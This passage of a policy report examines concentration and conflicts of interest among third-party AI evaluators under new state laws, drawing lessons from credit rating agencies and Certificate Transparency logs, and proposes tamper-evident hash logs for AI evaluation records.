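| 3 | 33% | 3,333 | 3 |
| 6 | 17% | 10,000 | 6 |

By the official's test, A looks most independent in the last row, where all six developers depend on it.

That dependence also makes A hard to discipline. SB 813 requires the agency to draw up procedures for suspending a designated organisation, and those procedures must take into account conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. A containment failure like Irregular's might well count as such a lapse. But if all six developers were A's clients, suspending it would force them all to look for a replacement at once, and the agency might accept A's assurances instead.

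Counting each auditor's clients is almost enough to detect concentration among auditors. California's registry under AB 1405 will list each auditor's qualifications and methods and the laws under which it works, but the Act doesn't require a list of clients. In Illinois, however, each developer must publish its auditor's report, with redactions, and send a copy to the state, so officials could see how many developers had hired the same firm. The Illinois audit provisions don't require officials to check, and neither those provisions nor the two California laws require a developer to change auditors periodically or have a second one ready.

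### A few expert bodies or several

Security is a good reason to limit the number of evaluators. If, hypothetically, each evaluator had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of leaking a developer's secrets, a developer using five would have a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one leak a year. According to CNA, Reuters reported in October that AI companies feared embedded staff might take proprietary information to competitors.

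If there are only a few evaluation bodies, they can also apply the same methods to every developer, which makes the results easier to compare. A body that every developer needs can refuse bad terms. If OpenAI's four evaluators had negotiated together, they might have obtained equal access for all. Because they negotiated separately, each had to consider that OpenAI could carry on with the other three. The case for this bargaining power is strongest when evaluation is compulsory, because a developer that can refuse all evaluation could also refuse a single powerful body.

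One reason to use several evaluators is that a single organisation's funders, friendships or hopes of future access can compromise its independence and bias all its judgements. Another is that they can use different methods, whereas a second evaluator with the same tests and habits would probably miss the same flaws. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for industry standards and suggesting that several groups get the same access as a company's own safety staff.

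Some of these arguments are compatible, because the number of evaluators in the market can differ from the number each developer uses. If six developers were split evenly among three evaluators, each developer would share its secrets with only one outside organisation, and one evaluator's failure would affect only two developers. Each developer would still lack a second method of evaluation, and results from different evaluators would be harder to compare. But for security and continuity, this arrangement looks better than a single body or a rule that every developer must admit every evaluator.

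A state could approve 20 evaluators and still have only one for a particular risk, so continuity also requires evaluators who can do each other's work. Apollo and METR will both look at whether OpenAI can detect models that misbehave covertly, so either could probably take over some of the other's assessment. Goodfire's analysis of models' internal workings would be harder for the other three to replace. None of the four projects duplicates SecureBio's biology tests or Irregular's hacking tests. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues write in their guidelines that proper evaluation also needs experts in areas such as privacy, mental health and physical safety.

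### Who pays and who can end access

All three state laws let developers pay their own auditors. Illinois and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on the result, but neither stops a developer from hiring a different auditor the following year. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, the auditor's expected loss is $1.5 million, more than the fee for the audit.

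Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with how bond sellers could shop for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A pool would remove much of the pressure only if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator. Otherwise the developer could still pick a more lenient one at the pool's expense. The pool would also become the field's main customer, and if its managers preferred one well-known organisation, they would produce the same concentration as the six developers do.

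Developers can also put pressure on evaluators by controlling access to models. Even a nonprofit funded by donations needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and under a voluntary arrangement the developer can decline to renew that permission. Illinois gives auditors a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although a developer may protect its secrets by requiring them to read documents on its premises and restricting their note-taking. SB 813 gives evaluators no comparable right. AB 1405 requires an auditor to report any material gaps in its access, so the client learns what the audit missed, but the report doesn't give the auditor the missing access.

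California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to admit embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Compulsory access would prevent a developer from shutting out an evaluator partway through the work for finding something embarrassing. The developer could still choose a different evaluator for the next assessment, unless the state also decided who selects evaluators.

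## Credit ratings: what happened when rules relied on three firms

Finance has long had laws that make companies pay for an outside judgement, though such laws are new in AI. For decades, American regulators let banks and brokers measure the risk of a bond by its credit rating, and nearly all ratings came from Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. In 2007 and 2008, many of the ratings these firms had given to mortgage securities turned out to be far too high. Congress later told regulators to stop relying on ratings, but the same three firms still dominate the business.

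### What a rating is and who pays for it

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to default (fail to pay on time) and how much lenders would recover if it did. S&P's scale runs from AAA down to D, which means the bond is already in default. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade" and the rest are "speculative grade". The scale lets investors compare thousands of bonds without reading each borrower's accounts.

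Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription. In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuer, the company that sells the bond. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) points out that this change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let investors share ratings for free. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 per cent of a bond's value, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond. If a better rating cuts the interest rate on that bond by a tenth of a percentage point, the issuer saves $500,000 a year, so it cares much more about the rating than about the fee.

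### How rules created demand

In 1936, federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that rating firms classed as speculative. According to Carrier Management (2013), the bigger step came in 1975, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings. Capital is the money a firm must have available to absorb losses. Brokers could hold less capital against a bond if at least two "nationally recognised" rating firms considered it investment grade. Other regulators soon adopted the "nationally recognised" label in their own rules.

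A rule for US banks that took effect in 2002 shows how much a rating could be worth:

| What the bank holds ($100 million) | Capital required |
|---|---|
| Ordinary home mortgages | $4 million |
| Mortgage securities rated AAA or AA | $1.6 million |
| Mortgage securities rated BB | $16 million |

A bank could cut its capital requirement by 60 per cent by exchanging its mortgages for highly rated securities made from similar mortgages. It benefited from the high rating even if its managers thought the rating too generous. The rule thus created captive demand for ratings, meaning demand that doesn't disappear when their quality falls.

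The rules also protected the established firms. An issuer that needs two ratings buys from both S&P and Moody's, so the two don't have to compete for its business. Newcomers needed recognition from the SEC to win customers, but its staff gave recognition by letter, without formal criteria, and mainly to firms whose ratings investors already used widely. By 2000, mergers had left only three recognised firms. Congress created a formal registration process in 2006.

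### One assumption in thousands of securities

Banks made mortgage securities by pooling home loans and dividing the payments into slices. The senior slice lost money only after the other slices had lost everything, so it could earn an AAA rating even if the loans were risky.

The senior slice is safer when the loans are less likely to default together. Suppose a pool has two loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and the senior slice loses money only if both default. The chance of a loss is 1 per cent if the defaults are independent, 5 per cent if one default makes the other 50 per cent likely, and 10 per cent if the loans always default together. An agency could therefore assess each loan perfectly and still be wrong about the slice's risk by a factor of ten.

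The agencies' models gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, which would make borrowers everywhere default at once. When prices did fall, thousands of securities failed for the same reason. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. It called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Egan-Jones (2026), a much smaller rating agency, quotes this line in a press release.

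An investor who had bought 100 different AAA mortgage securities was less diversified than they thought, because all 100 ratings depended on similar assumptions. The rules then made the damage worse. A downgrade from AAA to BB raised the capital requirement for a security tenfold on the same day for every bank that held it, when few of them could easily raise money or find buyers.

### Concentration, payment and shared assumptions

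The same three firms also rated company bonds, and issuers paid for those ratings too. Company ratings held up much better in the crisis, so concentration and payment by issuers alone can't explain why the ratings of mortgage securities failed.

Mortgage securities differed from corporate bonds in at least two ways. The agencies had little experience of how mortgage securities behaved in a national housing slump, and issuers could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding information. A company that sells bonds to the public can't do this, because its accounts are public and S&P and Moody's rate essentially all such US bonds whether or not the issuer pays.

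| Feature of the market | Effect on errors | What ten agencies instead of three would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Few agencies | One agency's error reached most investors | Errors would have spread less if the new agencies made different ones |
| Payment by issuers | Errors tended to favour issuers | Little, or the pressure to please issuers might have grown |
| Shared assumptions | The agencies were wrong at the same time | Little, unless the new agencies used different models |

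The fact that issuers paid the rating firms would have mattered less if investors had insisted on accurate ratings. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, telling his board in 2007 that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". He explained that issuers want high ratings and that investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded.

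### What Fitch's growth did to its rivals

Many politicians and regulators concluded that the ratings industry needed more competition. Becker and Milbourn tested this idea on company bonds, using the rise of Fitch. Fitch was founded in 1913 but remained small until it merged with another agency in 1997 and bought two more in 2000. Its share of ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

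Fitch's share grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the first and second halves of the study period, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. If competition improves ratings, S&P and Moody's should have become more accurate where Fitch gained most.

Becker and Milbourn calculated Fitch's share from about 1.1 million bond ratings issued between 1995 and 2006. They compared the ratings of Fitch's rivals with bond prices in over 100,000 trades by insurers, and compared S&P's company ratings with defaults three years later.

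All three of their tests pointed to worse ratings where competition was stronger:

- Ratings rose. When Fitch's share grew by 14 percentage points, about one company in five moved up a step, for example from A− to A. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the figure was one in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker.
- Ratings revealed less about prices. Moving from an industry with a low Fitch share to one with a high share weakened the link between a bond's rating and its yield (the return the market demands) by about a third.
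- Ratings predicted defaults less well, as the table below shows.

| How many times as likely to default | Fitch share of 13% | Median Fitch share | Fitch share of 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative-grade companies compared with investment-grade ones | 7.7 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Companies rated B+ compared with those rated BBB | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The effect on rating levels was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating. That fits the idea that competition made the agencies more eager to please.

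Fitch's growth wasn't a controlled experiment. Fitch might have expanded where companies were getting stronger or where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn found little sign of either. Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profits, and accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong. The default test also rests on only 186 defaults, 40 of them by companies rated investment grade.

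*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) challenged this result. It used the same measure of competition but controlled differently for hidden differences between industries, and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. Evidence from other markets is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study in which ratings of insurers improved when a second agency entered. So more competition doesn't reliably make ratings worse, but there is little reason to expect it alone to improve them.

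Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. For example, an agency might be able to earn an extra $1 million by inflating a rating, with a 20 per cent chance that investors find out and stop trusting it. If its future profits are worth $10 million, the expected loss is $2 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If competition has cut those profits to $4 million, the expected loss is $800,000, so it does better by inflating the rating.

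### Shopping for a favourable rating

Competition between rating agencies can also mislead investors, even when every agency is honest. *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, presents a mathematical model in which issuers see a rating before deciding whether to buy and publish it, and some investors take published ratings at face value. With several agencies, an issuer can publish only the favourable ratings, and the market can work less well than it would with a monopoly.

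In a simple example, each agency has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a weak bond for a strong one.

| Number of agencies | Chance that the issuer has a favourable rating to publish | Chance that most ratings are favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |

Adding rating agencies can help or harm investors, depending on who controls which ratings are published. If the issuer chooses, going from one agency to five makes investors about four times as likely to see a mistaken good rating. If investors see all five ratings and follow the majority, they are about one-twelfth as likely to be misled as they would be with one agency. A major bond index adopted the second approach in July 2005, when it began to classify each bond by the middle of its three ratings.

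Shared models would prevent this kind of shopping because every agency would give the same answer, but all of them would be wrong together 10 per cent of the time. Independent methods are safer only when the issuer can't hide the results it dislikes.

In the model, agencies also inflate ratings on purpose, and more so in booms, when more investors trust the ratings and failures that could expose the inflation are rarer. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro propose that issuers should pay before they learn the rating and that the agency should always publish it. Both parts are necessary because an agency paid in advance could still suppress a bad rating to keep a client.

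American insurers may provide a current example. Their investments increasingly have private ratings, which rating agencies show only to selected investors. Private ratings made up 42 per cent of the securities filings that insurance regulators reviewed in 2024, up from 25 per cent in 2023, according to SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80 per cent of the private ratings that insurers use.

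The regulators have compared some private ratings with their own assessments. According to newspaper reports that Scope Ratings (2026) submitted to a European regulator, small agencies' ratings were about three steps higher than the regulators', and large agencies' ratings were about two steps higher. Scope competes with these agencies, and the regulators could be too strict. The comparison suggests that an agency's size accounts for only about one step of the three-step gap. The other two could come from pressures that all agencies face.

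### Did concentration fall once the rules changed?

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed references to ratings from several federal laws and ordered agencies to replace them in their own rules. Banks now have to judge for themselves whether a borrower can meet its commitments, and their capital requirements for mortgage securities come from a formula based on the underlying loans.

| Date | Measure | Result | Source |
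|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | Three largest firms' share of US ratings | 98.8% | Carrier Management |
| End of 2012 | Three largest firms' share of US ratings | 96.5% | Carrier Management |
| SEC report cited in March 2026 | S&P's share of US ratings | 50% | Egan-Jones |
| SEC report cited in March 2026 | Moody's share of US ratings | 31.7% | Egan-Jones |

The last two rows leave 18.3 per cent for Fitch and all the smaller agencies together. S&P had about 1,055,000 of the 2.11 million ratings and Moody's 670,000. The squares of their two percentage shares alone add up to about 3,505, compared with 3,333 for a market split evenly among three firms, so the US market is more concentrated than that. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a newer report, dated April 2026, so the current shares may differ slightly.

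These figures count all ratings in force, many of them on bonds that will run for decades, so they would be slow to reflect a change in new business. But revenue also remained concentrated. According to Carrier Management, the three firms' share of revenue edged up from 94 to 94.7 per cent while their share of ratings was falling. In the United Kingdom, where Dodd-Frank doesn't apply, the index based on revenue rose from 2,789 in 2023 to 2,843 in 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*.

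Some captive demand remained after the federal rules were removed. State insurance rules still use ratings, and many investors name particular agencies in their own policies. The Californian public pension fund CalPERS accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several investment programmes, according to the newsletter Open Banker, which argues for changing such policies. Regulators can't easily change what thousands of investors have written into their contracts.

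One part of the market did change. *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2012) reported that the three firms issued 91 per cent of ratings on asset-backed securities, a category that includes mortgage securities. *Fitch Still Tops in RMBS, S&P Takes Crown in ABS* (Bancroft, 2025) reported that by 2024 the leading agencies for mortgage securities without government backing were Fitch, Kroll and DBRS. Kroll and DBRS may have won this business with better ratings or with more generous ones, and we can't tell which from market shares.

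Rules meant to keep agencies honest can also hold back small ones. The SEC bars an agency from rating for any client that supplied 10 per cent or more of its revenue in the previous year, so an agency whose clients all ask for ratings needs at least 11 of them. In March 2026 the SEC refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption. Egan-Jones complained that small firms naturally depend more on each client. That is true, but the SEC's underlying point, that a dependent agency is easier to pressure, is also right. In August the SEC also refused to recognise Egan-Jones's ratings of government bonds and asset-backed securities because its application contained inaccurate information, according to *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (Corso, 2026).

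### How well the comparison fits AI evaluators

AI evaluation resembles the rating business in who pays and how few firms do the work. Compulsory audits, like those in Illinois from 2028, will also guarantee evaluators some business. But under the Illinois law, a developer benefits more from having an audit than from getting a favourable verdict, whereas a bank could hold less capital against a security only if its rating was high. If a future rule allowed a developer to release a model only after an approved evaluator had cleared it, the incentives would be much more like those in the rating business in 2006.

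Unreleased AI models are more like mortgage securities than company bonds. S&P can rate a company that never hired it, but no outsider can test a model before release without the developer's permission. A developer could therefore commission several evaluations and publish only the best, or give each evaluator a narrow task on which it expects the model to do well. Once a model is public, anyone can test it, and the results are like ratings an issuer didn't request.

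The 10 per cent rule would be hard to copy, because an evaluator whose only clients were the six companies in the White House Accord would break it even if it split its work equally among them. Regulators could more easily copy the SEC's annual inspections, which check whether an agency followed its own methods and kept proper records. SEC staff found that one agency had failed to apply all the relevant methods to a borrower for about five years, although several committees had reviewed the rating (SEC, 2025). At another, a senior employee involved in sales had discussed with an analyst the need to change numerous ratings. Inspectors could look for both problems at an AI evaluator. They would be less likely to catch an assumption everybody shares, because an agency passes inspection if it correctly follows a bad model.

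The comparison is weakest on checking judgements against outcomes. A default is public, has a date and means roughly the same thing for every borrower. Becker and Milbourn could match about 18,700 yearly company ratings to what happened three years later. They could also compare ratings with bond prices, which reflect the opinions of many investors with money at stake. Nothing similar exists for a judgement that an AI model is safe enough to release. The developer may add safeguards after the evaluation, replace the model within months or never learn of a misuse, and people may disagree about whether the model caused a particular harm.

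Even with an agreed definition of failure, evaluators' track records would build up slowly. Suppose two evaluators each clear 20 models a year, and one is wrong about 1 per cent of the models it clears and the other about 2 per cent. Over ten years, the better evaluator would average two failures and the worse one four. But the worse one would have about a 24 per cent chance of two or fewer failures, which is no more than the better one's average.

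Reputation can work better for narrower claims. If an evaluator estimates how often attackers will get past a safeguard, other testers can check the estimate within weeks. Becker and Milbourn mention research finding that competition helps among stock analysts, whose short-term forecasts investors can soon compare with events. An evaluator could build a record on predictions that can be checked quickly, but estimating prompt-injection rates well wouldn't prove that it can recognise a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon.

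## Certificate Transparency: a shared log that survives the loss of an operator

False website certificates could stay hidden because there was no complete public list of certificates, much as a bond issuer could hide a rating it disliked. Certificate Transparency fills this gap with public logs. Chrome and Apple's software require each certificate to carry signed promises to log it from at least two log operators, so web users rarely notice when one operator fails.

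### How one issuer endangered users everywhere

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser has to check that the server belongs to the bank. The server sends a certificate, a file that links the website's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. Each browser has a list of trusted authorities and normally accepts a certificate for any website from any of them. The bank is therefore at risk from every authority on the list, however carefully it chose its own.

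DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers trusted worldwide. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports that an intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar found some of the false certificates on 19 July, after its staff restored a routine test that had stopped working, and revoked them. By the end of July, it believed the problem was over.

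It had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning he had received from Chrome, which ran extra checks on Google's own certificates. By then, attackers had been using the false certificate for weeks to impersonate Google, almost entirely to people in Iran. The investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses, which is only a rough guide to the number of people affected.

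DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder had taken over, and somebody had tampered with the logs. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. According to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year. The Dutch government and most browser makers stopped trusting the company, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

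Having more authorities would not have helped, because a breach at any one of them can affect any website. If 100 authorities each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 9.5 per cent. In the Irregular case, by contrast, separate evaluators would probably have confined the error to one laboratory.

### From submission to search

Three Google engineers designed the remedy: Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*. It usually works like this:

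1. The authority prepares a draft of the certificate, which browsers will not accept, and submits it to several public logs.
2. Each log checks that the draft comes from a known authority, which keeps out spam. It immediately returns a signed promise to include the certificate.
3. The authority copies these promises into the final certificate.
4. Each log adds the entry within a fixed time. Apple allows at most 24 hours for logs that follow the 2013 design and one minute for those that follow a newer one.
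5. When someone visits the website, the browser checks the promises and refuses to connect if there are too few.
6. Monitors, which are services that download the logs, search for certificates that a website's owner didn't request.

The logs can't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. An attacker who has one must either publish it in a log, where the website's owner can find it, or try to use a certificate that browsers reject. If this system had been in place in 2011, Google could have found the false certificate in about a day without depending on a Gmail user's warning, but someone would still have had to revoke it or get browsers to block it.

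A promise is also weaker than proof that the certificate is in the log. The web-security company Hardenize points out that an authority and two log operators could collude to sign promises for a certificate they never publish. If the authority runs one of the logs itself, as DigiCert does, it would need only one other log operator.

### Four entries and one root

A log uses hashes so that others can check that its operator has kept its promises and has not changed old entries. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash however long the data is, and changing a single letter gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find data that produces a chosen hash.

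The log arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree. A tree with four certificates, E1 to E4, looks like this:

```
           k            root
         /   \
        g     h
       / \   / \
      a   b c   d       hashes of the certificates
      |   | |   |
     E1  E2 E3  E4      certificates
```

The hash of E1 is a, the hash of E2 is b, and so on. The log combines a and b and hashes the result to get g. It gets h from c and d in the same way, and the root, k, from g and h. Then it signs and publishes k.

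To prove that E3 is in the log, the operator has to supply only d and g. Anyone who has E3 can do the rest:

| Step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hash E3 to get c |
| 2 | Hash c and d together to get h |
| 3 | Hash g and h together to get k |

If the result matches the signed root, E3 is in the tree. The person checking doesn't need to see the other three certificates. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof takes 20 hashes for a log with about a million entries and 30 for one with about a billion.

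Altering E2 would change b, g and the root, k, so anyone who had saved the old root could detect the change. The log's operator can also prove that entries have only been added. When the log contained just E1 and E2, its root was g. If the operator supplies h, anyone can confirm that g and h together produce the new root, k, so the first two entries are still there.

A dishonest log could still show one root to a website's owner and a different one to the victim of an attack. The 2013 design treats this as easy to detect, because people can compare the roots they see. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling are more cautious in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. They leave the method of comparison to others and say that without one, users have to trust each log.

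### Two logs, two operators

The current requirements come from Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*. For Apple, the table uses the rules announced in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021). Both columns on operators apply to promises inside the certificate, which is the usual place for them.

| Certificate's lifetime | Promises from separate logs | Chrome | Apple, as announced in 2021 |
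|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 180 days | 2 | At least two operators | At most one promise counts per operator |
| Over 180 days (up to 398 for Apple) | 3 | At least two operators | At most two promises count per operator |

The rules are worded differently, but each requires at least two operators. Apple said it would not initially enforce its operator rule by technical means. Android uses the same numbers as Chrome.

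At least one of the logs must still be approved when the browser checks the certificate. The others may have lost approval, provided they signed their promises before losing it.

Chrome rejects a certificate that has too few promises from approved logs, but it stops enforcing this rule if it has not received a new list of approved logs for 70 days. An out-of-date browser would not recognise promises from newer logs, so enforcing the rule would block more and more legitimate websites.

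The operator rule matters because one organisation's logs can fail together. In 2022 DigiCert reported unrecoverable database failures in several of its Yeti logs, and Chrome retired them as a group (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*).

Suppose a certificate has promises from two logs, and each log has a 2 per cent chance of being retired during the certificate's life. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both logs is 0.04 per cent. But if the same operator runs both logs, and half of each log's risk comes from faults that would hit both, the chance is at least 1 per cent, or at least 25 times as high.

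### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

Early on 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter calculated a root from the first 65,569,149 entries in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. This root did not match the one the log had signed. Andrew Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, as he describes in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). One bit of that entry's hash had changed before the log signed the root. The two hashes in Ayer's message to the policy mailing list differ only in their first byte, which should have been 10110111 but was 10110110.

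The probable cause was a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. O'Brien (2021) wrote in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that there was no evidence DigiCert was at fault.

DigiCert could not repair the log. To keep the wrong hash, it would have had to find an entry that produced it, which is computationally infeasible. Correcting the hash would have changed a root that DigiCert had already signed, and the repair would have looked like tampering to anyone who compared the old and new roots.

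A backup copy would not have helped either, because the tree itself contained the wrong hash. Copies do help with other faults. According to the incident report *Oak 2022* (2022), Let's Encrypt found 370 corrupted entries in one of its logs and retrieved the correct data from Google's copy.

Yeti 2022 stopped accepting certificates, and Chrome retired it with effect from 21 July 2021. Websites kept working because promises signed before that date still counted towards the total. For a certificate with two promises inside it, Chrome's rule had these results:

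| Status of the two logs | Does the certificate still work? |
|---|---|
| Both approved | Yes |
| One retired after signing its promise | Yes |
| Both retired after signing their promises | No, the website needs a new certificate |

Certificate authorities could switch new certificates to other logs. Ayer counted seven earlier log failures, none of which had affected web users. Even if both of a certificate's logs fail, the owner can get a replacement. Ayer considers such a double failure the least likely reason for needing one early.

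Some websites broke in March 2023 because their certificates had too few valid promises. According to SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023), websites hosted by Cloudflare avoided this because Cloudflare checks each certificate and obtains extra promises if necessary. The backup logs worked for websites whose host had checked, but other owners may have learned of the problem only when visitors saw an error.

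Yeti was also a fairly easy test of the design. Chrome still required one promise from a Google log in 2021, so any certificate that met this rule and used Yeti also had a promise from Google. If all of Google's logs had stopped instead, existing certificates could have kept working, but authorities could not have issued new ones that met Chrome's rule.

*Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that Google introduced the requirement because there were few log operators in the early days. Chrome replaced it with the two-operator rule for certificates issued from 15 April 2022 (O'Brien, 2022, *Chrome CT Policy Update*). By then Chrome had also begun to audit log operators' promises, so it relied less on Google's own logs to guard against dishonest operators.

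### How much concentration remains

Only a few organisations run approved logs, among them Google, DigiCert, Let's Encrypt and Cloudflare. DigiCert (2020) described its logs as a service to the industry. If logs earn little money, that would help explain why so few organisations run them.

Operators may also share software. Before Chrome's 2022 change, Hardenize noted that most logs ran the same code, so one critical flaw could compromise several of them. Past failures suggest that shared design choices matter more than bad luck. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log.

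| Root cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Signing promises before adding the certificates | 6 |
| Unsuitable storage, such as a conventional database | 6 |
| Unknown, but probably signing too early | 4 |
| Fragile configuration | 2 |
| Cosmic ray | 2 |
| Manual administration | 1 |
| Too few resources | 1 |
| Security breach | 1 |

In six cases, a log signed a promise to include a certificate and never included it. Ayer recommends that logs sign a promise only after the certificate is safely in the tree, store their data in simple files and guard against configuration mistakes. He estimates that these changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. A second log is far more useful when failures are spread out, as these were over ten years, than when one flaw affects every log at once.

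The browser rules would not detect log operators that share a cloud supplier. Chrome treats two operators as distinct if they have separate entries in its list, so two that rent computers in the same data centre could satisfy the rule. Hardenize adds that a government could compel operators in the same country to cooperate. An AI company that wanted independent logs would have to ask about the operators' suppliers and countries itself.

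Browser makers also have power, because they decide which logs to accept. Apple can reject or retire any log at its discretion. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* sets out a separate application process, and Google can change the policy. A certificate has to work on both companies' products, so a log that only one of them accepts is much less useful.

Google therefore makes the most popular browser, runs its own logs and decides whether other organisations' logs count in Chrome. Google treated DigiCert fairly over Yeti, but an operator that disagreed with its decision would have had no one else to appeal to. Certificate authorities also have to follow Google's decisions. DigiCert (2026) said it would log every public certificate from 1 June 2026 because Google's rules for authorities required it.

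Monitoring may also concentrate in a few organisations, because reading the logs takes a lot of work. In the thread *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025), Bas Westerbaan wrote that his organisation could download about 70 entries a second from that log but needed about 120 to keep up. Its backlog had already reached about 100 million entries and would grow by about 4.3 million a day at that rate. He attributed the shortfall to the log's limits on requests from each IP address. A website owner would struggle to do this alone and will usually rely on a monitoring service, but the browser rules don't require a minimum number of monitoring services.

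The design may change again. A draft from the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, would let certificate authorities keep their own logs while other organisations countersign them. The system's independence would then depend mostly on the countersigners.

### What AI logs could borrow

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note that the same method can record any digital data. AI companies already use it for some purposes. Private Cloud Compute runs some of Apple's AI features on Apple's servers. Apple puts a hash of each version of the software in a public log, and a user's device sends requests only to servers that can prove they are running a listed version. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, can record signatures on AI models in a public log, which helps users check that a downloaded file is the one its publisher signed.

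These uses cover software and model files, not industry-wide records of how laboratories test their models or how the models respond to users. Those records are harder to publish than certificates, which are public anyway. Website owners also know which certificates they requested, and browsers can refuse any that are missing from the logs.

| AI record | What a public log could contain | Who could spot a false record |
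|---|---|---|
| Test configuration | The settings, or a hash if the test is secret | The developer that commissioned the test |
| Evaluation report | A redacted report and a hash of the full one | The evaluator and anyone allowed to read the full report |
| Private conversation | Only a hash | The user, if they kept a copy |

Test configurations look like the best thing to log first. If an evaluator kept the dated run records proposed in SC Media and put a hash of each one in a public log before the run, it could not change a record afterwards without detection. Developers whose runs used the same faulty configuration could then check the evaluator's account against evidence from before the incident.

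A log could also make it harder to hide unwelcome results. If evaluators had to log each evaluation before starting it, a developer that commissioned five evaluations and published one would leave four entries without published results. A regulator could enforce this by rejecting any report without an earlier entry, as browsers reject unlogged certificates. The developer could still run informal trials first and commission an official evaluation only once it expected to do well.

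A developer could build a Merkle tree of each day's private conversations and publish only the 32-byte root, which can cover a million conversations. If investigators later needed to examine one, the developer could give them that conversation and 20 hashes (640 bytes) to prove that it was in the tree, without revealing any of the others.

DigiNotar shows why it would help to publish the root outside the developer's servers. If the developer published a new root to an outside log every hour, an intruder who took over the developer's servers could falsify new records but could not alter those more than an hour old without causing a mismatch with the published root. Using two outside operators would protect the roots if one closed or a competitor bought it.

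A hash can't show that a record was true. If an evaluator wrongly recorded that a test environment had no internet access, the log would preserve the mistake. LiteLLM's malicious October release carried a valid signature from the project's own release process, so a log of signatures would have accepted it.

Hashes also cannot prove that a set of records is complete. A developer could leave a conversation out of the day's tree, and the root would still be valid. The user could expose the omission only with a signed receipt for the conversation, like a log's signed promise to include a certificate. Numbering the records would reveal gaps in the sequence, but not a conversation that was never numbered.

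Hashes can also reveal short or predictable records. If a record contains only "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random number to the record before hashing prevents this, and the developer can reveal the number to investigators later. Everyone also has to agree on an exact format, since an export that adds a single space to a record changes its hash.

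If the log published the records themselves, nobody could remove an entry without breaking it. LiteLLM's bug that copied API keys into ordinary logs would have done more damage if those logs had been public and permanent. If the log publishes only hashes, a developer can delete a conversation for privacy and leave the tree intact. But if the developer deletes the only copy, investigators can't recover the model's output.

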